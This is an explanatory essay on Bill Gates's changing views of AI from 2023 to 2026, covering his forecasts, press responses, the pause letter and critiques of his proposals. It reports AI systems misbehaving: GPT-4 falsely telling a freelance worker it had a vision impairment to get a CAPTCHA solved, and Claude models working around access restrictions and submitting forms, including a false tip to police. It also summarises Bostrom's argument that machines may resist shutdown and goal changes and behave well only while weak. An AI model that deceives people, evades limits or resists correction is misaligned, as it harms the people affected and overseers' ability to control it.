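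Gates was at least partly right about scale. Some of the largest gains since then have come from another source, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for reaching correct answers. Models trained this way learn to work through a problem in steps, notice mistakes and try another approach. Whether or not this counts as metacognition, it looks a good deal like what Gates had asked for. OpenAI released its first such reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, less than three months after his remark. It was a language model, and it didn't need the explicit symbols that Marcus expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists four drivers of progress that have all kept working so far: training on more data, reinforcement learning, longer thinking, and software that lets models act as agents.

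So the defence was reasonable in March 2023 but is much weaker now. Strong AI may still need some further invention, perhaps for vision or for learning from experience, but few people could now confidently say that language models were not a step towards it.

### Does a machine need its own goals?

Gates's first reason for thinking that strong AI was no closer was that AI did not control the physical world. This was only roughly true, because driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco. More importantly, software can affect the physical world through people. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described a test in which the model, with help from researchers, got a freelance worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The same testers found that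 GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources on its own, which supports Gates's view that this model was not close to escaping control.

On goals, Gates cited a recent New York Times article about a conversation in which, he wrote, ChatGPT "declared it wanted to become a human". He almost certainly meant Kevin Roose's article from February 2023, which was about the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, rather than ChatGPT. Bing's chatbot told Roose that it wanted to be alive and that it loved him. Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The two chatbots were easy to confuse, but the mistake attributed to OpenAI an embarrassing episode for Microsoft, the company Gates had founded and still advised.

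Gates concluded that Roose's conversation with the chatbot was no sign of "meaningful independence", and he was probably right. Roose had asked it about its "shadow self", and a model that has learned from human writing can easily continue a story about a machine that longs for freedom. But the episode was evidence of a more ordinary control problem, because Microsoft had tested the chatbot before releasing it to the public and it still behaved in a way the company did not want. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

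Gates then recommended three books that had shaped his thinking. Their authors disagree about how dangerous AI is, but none thinks the danger depends on a machine inventing its own goals.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine would not become kind or wise just by being very clever. He adds that very different goals lead to similar intermediate ones. Even a harmless-looking goal set by programmers, such as making as many paperclips as possible, can give a machine reason to avoid being switched off, to keep people from changing its goal, and to acquire resources, because each of these helps it make more paperclips. The machine may also behave well while it is weak, since misbehaving would get it corrected.

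The physicist Max Tegmark makes a related argument in *Life 3.0* (2017). He argues that the risk comes from a very capable system whose goals differ from ours, rather than from malice. He points out that someone chased by a heat-seeking missile would not be reassured to hear that machines cannot have goals. He divides the task of making AI safe into getting it to learn our goals, adopt them, and keep them as it becomes more intelligent.

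Jeff Hawkins, an engineer turned neuroscientist, is much less worried. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021) he argues that intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world, and that such a model has no goals or emotions of its own. People's drives come from older parts of the brain, and a machine would have to get its drives from its designers. Hawkins thinks a misaligned goal is unlikely to end in disaster, because the machine would have to obey our first request but ignore later ones, and also command enough resources to defeat every attempt to stop it. He also thinks that today's deep learning does not lead to real intelligence, so his book may be one source of Gates's confidence that strong AI was no closer.

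Gates's test, whether an AI can set its own goals, fits none of these views well. If Bostrom and Tegmark are right, an AI that cannot set its own goals can still be dangerous when pursuing goals people give it. On Hawkins's view, even a very intelligent machine would have only the goals its designers built in, so GPT-4's inability to set its own goals is little evidence of how far away such a machine is.

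Evidence from 2026 supports this on a small scale. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. They submitted forms they should have left alone and got around limits on what they could reach. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Anthropic classed most of this behaviour as "persistence", meaning that a model that cannot finish its task "works around a restriction instead of stopping". As far as anyone can tell, the models were pursuing assigned tasks past the limits people had set, not goals they had formed themselves. This is a mild version of what Bostrom and Tegmark describe.

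Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, though it was assessing its own product. The company could still step in, as Hawkins would expect, and it turned off internet access for all its internal tests. But it could step in only after noticing a problem, and in one case it took more than two months to discover what a model had done, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

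### A decade or a century?

Gates's range for AGI, from about 2033 to 2123, is so wide that hardly any forecast could contradict it. Even so, some well-informed people now expect AGI before the range begins. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 65% chance that "minimal AGI", a system that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, will arrive before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless progress is deliberately and substantially slowed. One reason is an outside estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI is helping with the research.

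Other forecasters give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record on other forecasts, said 2047. These dates are consistent with Gates's essay. Under the log-uniform reading of his range, the midpoint is about 32 years after the essay, in late 2054.

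The forecasts disagree partly because they predict different milestones. Beating top professionals in every office occupation is much harder than matching a typical person's thinking. The panel also answered before the advances of the summer and autumn. Todd compared earlier forecasts with the last 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

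If Legg's date is wrong by the same factor of up to three, minimal AGI would arrive by about early 2030, three years before Gates's range begins. It would still fall short of the system Gates had in mind, which could do everything a human brain can, with no practical limit on speed or memory, so his estimate of a decade may still prove about right. But a decade was the short end of his range, and nearly four of those years have passed.

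## How did others respond, and how did Gates change his mind?

Hardly anyone who responded to the essay in March 2023 discussed Gates's claim that the risk of losing control of AI was no more urgent than before. Most wrote about how big the change would be and who would benefit from it.

### The first responses

Headline writers mostly chose Gates's comparisons with earlier technology. At TIME, *Bill Gates Believes Generative AI Will Be 'Revolutionary'* (Chow, 2023) led with his word for the two demonstrations, "revolutionary". PC Gamer's *Bill Gates says the AI revolution is as fundamental* also listed the inventions, from the microprocessor to the mobile phone. Fortune ran three stories in two days. Prakash led with inequity. *Bill Gates predicts A.I. will change the world more and faster* (Hetzner, 2023) led with the personal computer, and *Bill Gates says that the A.I. revolution means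 everyone will have their* (Bove, 2023) led with the "white collar" assistant.

None of these five headlines mentions superintelligence or loss of control. Prakash's article has one sentence on AI "running amok" and leaves out how urgent Gates thought the problem was. This is roughly what one would expect, since Gates had given the subject little space.

The programmer Simon Willison (2023) linked to the essay on his blog the same day and noted that it focused on "the philanthropy angle". In *What if Bill Gates is right about AI?*, another technology writer accepts Gates's main comparison "for a moment", treats him as an expert witness on paradigm shifts, and asks what earlier shifts suggest about the path AI will take.

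Elon Musk was ruder, writing on Twitter on 27 March about his early meetings with Gates: "His understanding of A.I. was limited. Still is." *Elon Musk takes a shot at Bill Gates in ongoing feud* (Pringle, 2023) traces years of such remarks between the two men, on subjects from vaccines to electric lorries. Musk had helped to found OpenAI in 2015, so he may well have heard Gates's early doubts about language models. But he gave no argument and did not say which part of the essay was wrong.

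Per Axbom (2023), a Swedish writer on digital ethics, made the most pointed criticism. He asked why Gates thought governments would succeed in spreading the benefits of AI, and what they would have to do today to limit the harm. He also complained that Gates never mentioned involving the people he intended to help or the energy these applications would use. Axbom was a little hard on Gates about governments, since Gates did say they should retrain workers and work with companies on the risks, though he gave few details. But Axbom was right about energy. Gates discussed climate change only as a problem that AI might help with.

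Gates's essay drew little response from people who work on AI safety. On LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, somebody posted a link to it with a "30s update" on his views about control. The few short comments were about timelines and what would count as "true AI". One commenter noted that forecasts of AGI on the prediction site Metaculus had moved noticeably in recent months, and linked to a post about them. Nobody in the thread pointed out that if forecasters expected AGI sooner because of the same advances that had impressed Gates, this was evidence against his claim that the problem of control was "no more urgent".

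### The pause letter

The big public argument about AI safety that spring was over an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The letter was dated 22 March 2023, one day after Gates's essay, but was not a reply to it, and it became news a week later. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, wrote one of the three books Gates had just recommended.

The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, so that developers and outside experts could agree on safety rules. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 1,100 others signed in the first week, according to Pringle (2023), in *‘It won’t solve the challenges’*.

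Gates responded on 3 April, telling Reuters, "I don't think asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges." He said he did not understand who the signatories thought could stop, whether every country would agree to stop, or why they should. Later that year he told ABC News that "you're probably hurting yourself" if you pause only "the good guys".

Gates's objection to asking only one group to pause doesn't quite fit the letter, since the signatories wanted every laboratory to stop and governments to step in if necessary. His point about other countries was much better, because the letter contained no plan for getting them to agree. Signatures also couldn't be relied on, since Musk signed the letter and then announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Gates's last question, why anyone should stop at all, depends on how dangerous the next models will be, and he would soon change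 his mind about that.

### From "no threat" to "net negative"

Gates already held both of his main 2026 worries about AI ten years earlier, so his views did not move steadily from optimism to alarm. In 2015 he said that superintelligence concerned him. At the Code Conference in June 2016, he named two challenges from AI, the loss of jobs and keeping people in control of super-intelligent machines, according to Slashdot's *Bill Gates*. He also called AI the "holy grail". By 2017 he had already proposed taxing robots.

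Gates's optimism in March 2023 looks more like an interruption. When an interviewer on a Financial Times podcast asked him on 1 March whether strong AI worried him, he replied, "It's fine, there's no threat" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says A.I. is 'quite dangerous technology'*). That answer was offhand, and the essay three weeks later was more careful, hedging with "possibly" and leaving open what a strong AI's goals might be. In May he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. He may have seen no contradiction, because a distant danger can deserve attention without becoming more urgent, but few readers of the essay would have expected him to sign.

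On 11 July 2023 Gates published another post, *The risks of AI are real but manageable*. He wrote that the future of AI was "not as grim as some people think or as rosy as others think". *What Bill Gates Thinks About the Risks From AI* (Henshall, 2023), TIME's report on the post, quotes this line at the top. Gates pointed out that people had not banned cars after the first crash, but had introduced speed limits and licences. He set aside superintelligence to focus on nearer risks such as faked videos and cyberattacks. He also suggested a global body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which led to the headline *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023).

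By January 2025 Gates had given up two of the essay's main ideas. He told Wired, in an interview quoted by investingLive (2025), that he "absolutely" believed AGI was coming in the next few years, whereas the essay had said a decade or a century. He added that anybody who compared AI to electricity, tractors or microcomputers did not get it, because this was "not a productivity aid for humans". He also thought there was no mechanism to slow AI down. That summer he told CNN that AI was "improving at a rate that surprises me", as Fortune (2025) reported.

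His tone changed more slowly. In his January 2026 annual letter, Gates (2026) was "still an optimist" because of what AI would do for innovation. *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon* (Pringle, 2026) covered the two risks that the letter singled out, misuse by bad actors and disruption to jobs. The letter did not single out loss of control.

Seven months later, on 26 August 2026, Gates published *The turbulent AI era is here. The choices we make now are critical*, an essay of nearly 6,000 words. An abridged version appeared as *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, and an Italian translation as *L’era turbolenta dell’AI è arrivata*. Gates wrote that AI would be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice", and that the world was not preparing for it. He was blunter in an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an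 AI transition* (2026), where he said that on the current course there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome".

| | March 2023 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | AI helps office workers and frees people for teaching and care | Many jobs "disappear forever"; far fewer remain without the right policies |
| Loss of control | Possible, but "no more urgent" than before | AI systems already sometimes act in unintended ways, and people could lose control of them |
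| Slowing down | Asks whether to prevent strong AI, gives no answer | Would probably support a credible global plan, but expects none |
| Past technology | As fundamental as the PC, the Internet and the mobile phone | Such analogies are "misleading" |
| Health and farming | A full section on health, a short passage on farming | Large gains in both; farming is where poor countries will benefit fastest |
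| His financial interests | Mentions Microsoft's products but not its investment in OpenAI | States his ties to the industry and where the profits go |

Gates's view on slowing down has changed less than it seems. He still doubts that countries would agree to stop, which was his best objection to the pause letter, but he no longer asks "why to stop".

Gates has completely changed his reasoning about jobs. He now argues that earlier shifts, such as the one from farms to offices, took several generations and created new work that needed human thinking. AI can do that thinking, so the new work may not need people either. AI is also spreading faster than the PC, which took about 20 years to change office life because people had to write the software, bring down the price and learn how to use it. AI runs on devices people already own and takes instructions in ordinary language.

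The 2026 essay also partly answered Axbom's criticism. Gates wanted workers, community leaders and others who are seldom heard to help decide what happens, and he mentioned local worries about the energy and water that data centres use. He presented those worries mainly as a reason some people might try to stop AI altogether, and he did not estimate the impact.

### His financial interests

In 2026 Gates wrote that he had benefited enormously from the technology industry and still had financial ties to it, although he had diversified. He also works with Microsoft and other AI companies as chair of the Gates Foundation. He said that any profits from his investments would go to the foundation, and that readers could decide for themselves whether all this biased his view.

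This was an improvement on 2023, when his optimism suited Microsoft and he did not mention its investment. The new essay suits the company much less, since a tax on AI use would fall on Microsoft's customers. That makes the warning somewhat more believable, at least with regard to his financial motives.

Gates should have said more about his foundation's $200 million partnership with Anthropic, whose programming tool helped to change his mind and whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has issued similar warnings. He listed Anthropic among the foundation's partners, alongside OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but did not give the sum. In his New York Times interview, which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, he defended Amodei as "the person who's the most open about the downsides". Gates may well be right, and the partnership is for charitable work, but he is hardly a detached judge of Amodei.

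### Why he changed

The first reason Gates gives is Claude Code. Programming is the subject he knows best, and he told The New York Times that AI was now "in a meaningful sense better than I am" at it. On GeekWire's podcast, he compared this to the shock of 2022. He had not expected "a statistical machine" to learn to read, or to write better code than people do.

As with the biology exam, a demonstration in a field he cared about influenced Gates more than general arguments did. But he had already changed his AGI forecast and dropped the comparison with the PC more than a year earlier. Claude Code is therefore probably a better explanation for why he spoke so loudly in 2026 than for why he came to think AI was different.

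His second reason is that the industry had ignored its own warning signs. He told GeekWire that people in AI had said for years that they would stop and think hard if AI made it easier to build a bioweapon or launch a cyberattack, if people became emotionally dependent on machines, if large numbers of jobs disappeared, or if developers lost control. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said.

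His evidence is uneven, and his claim depends heavily on the phrase "in the process of". He wrote that AI was starting to play a part in cyberattacks, and that the best security experts he knew were frightened. On emotional dependence, he cited a study of more than 1,100 users of AI companions, in which those who used them most intensely and personally felt worst. He admitted that the research is thin and mixed, and lonely people may turn to chatbots more. On jobs, he pointed to falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations, which is far short of mass unemployment.

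Gates changed his mind most about loss of control. He had expected it to be a problem for "many years from now", and now says "we're seeing lack of control". He referred GeekWire to an August podcast with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Greenblatt argued that as AI systems become more capable, their builders understand less of what happens inside them, and that sufficiently advanced systems could work against their creators. Gates now judges control by whether AI systems sometimes do things their designers did not intend, rather than by whether they can set their own goals, as he did in 2023. The new test is better, and current models already fail it.

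He also says that executives share his fears in private, and that colleagues tell those who speak up that they are hurting the industry while it tries to raise trillions of dollars. Axios reports that he named many of these leaders in his interview but does not print the names, so outsiders cannot check the claim. It is at least plausible, because several laboratory heads signed the same statement on extinction that he did.

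### What he wants, and what he still expects to go well

Gates made three main proposals. He wants new national bodies to coordinate AI policy across government, and an international organisation that draws on nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the treaties protecting the ozone layer. He wants to tax robots and AI tokens, the small units of text by which companies measure and bill AI use. He also wants to keep some jobs for people even when machines could do them, an idea he calls "Human Reserved". He told GeekWire that he had used conversations with Claude to work through ways to raise the reserved share of work to 40%, with shorter days and earlier retirement.

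Gates was most specific about biology. He said any model that can design new molecules, including free ones, should come under compulsory monitoring, and companies should not be able to copy a model elsewhere and strip the monitoring out. That would be very hard to enforce for a model anyone can download. In his executive order of June 2026, President Trump instead asked companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, and ruled out licensing. Gates said "the whole thing seems so empty to me" and wanted to know what result would count as a failure and what would happen then.

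He still expects AI to do more good than harm in the poorest countries, where doctors, teachers and farm advisers are scarce, and he thinks job losses will reach rich countries first. His greatest hopes are for farming. Most farmers in poor countries get no reliable weather forecasts or advice on seeds, soil and disease, and Gates believes they will soon have better advice than the richest farmers get today. His foundation says early users of such tools are seeing "meaningful boosts in their yields and incomes", though it supports the work it is describing. In the United States, he expects AI to help small hospitals with diagnosis and to help people with the forms required for health insurance or food aid.

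Gates also enjoys using AI. He told GeekWire that if he wants to understand sodium batteries at three in the morning, there is now "no reason to go to sleep", and that for productivity "we are in heaven". Asked whether he was still an optimist, he didn't answer directly but said he didn't think being pessimistic was helpful.

### Responses to the 2026 essay

Gizmodo partly welcomed Gates's essay, writing that "to his credit" it did not read like a sales pitch presented as a call for safety. Tech Brew reported that Gates thought he might now be the "shrillest voice" on AI risk, and wondered whether people would listen. Serious Insights' *Bill Gates and AI Turbulence* agreed with him about the turbulence but suggested he might be wrong about its cause.

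Some of the hostility was about Gates himself. He had spent much of the year answering questions about his past meetings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, including nearly six hours before a congressional committee in June. GeekWire notes that he is not accused of wrongdoing. A popular comment under Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development* said he should learn about boundaries. Gates conceded to The New York Times that his wealth and his years running Microsoft might make him a flawed messenger. All this probably lost him some of the audience he wanted, though it has no bearing on whether he is right.

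Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, answered the proposals in detail. He thought Gates had "the diagnosis right but the prescription mostly wrong". He accepted that young workers were suffering first, citing a Stanford estimate that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their peers. But the same researchers saw no widespread job losses, and US unemployment in July was 4.1%.

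Etzioni would adopt the robot tax at once, because an employer pays payroll tax on a worker but can write off a robot in the first year. He rejected the token tax because it would fall hardest on uses Gates wants to protect. A class learning calculus from an AI tutor, for example, might use far more tokens than a model that replaces a call centre of 40 people. Gates wrote that the tax should spare such uses, but he didn't explain how officials would tell which tokens to exempt.

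Etzioni also pointed out that the price of a million tokens from a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. If the tax were a percentage of the price, people would have to use about 280 times as many tokens to bring in the same money. A fixed tax would avoid that problem, but a charge of $2 per million tokens, a tenth of the original price, would be nearly 29 times the later price. It would give customers a strong reason to use Chinese models or run AI on their own computers, where a tax is hard to collect.

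On reserved jobs, Etzioni agreed that a person should deliver the news of an incurable disease, but he objected that care work already lacks people. Home health and personal care aides in the United States earn a median of $34,900 a year, and the government projects about 765,000 openings annually through 2034. He argued that if the work were reserved for humans, the only families to get care in practice would be those who can pay, as Gates's could when his father had Alzheimer's disease. Etzioni would spend money on training and better pay, and let machines cover the hours when nobody is there. He disclosed that he sits on the board of ElliQ, which makes an AI companion for old people, so he has an interest in the answer too. Even so, the shortage is real, and he has support from Gates's own example of Japan, which might welcome robot carers because it has too few young people.

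Etzioni preferred existing regulators to new ones, since the US agencies for medicines and consumer protection can already act against bad medical AI and AI fraud. He did not discuss loss of control or engineered diseases, for which it is harder to name an agency that could act. But he shared Gates's sense of urgency. In *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*, he told Hutchinson (2026) that it was not too late to deal with the problems AI was creating, but "it may well be too late three years from now".
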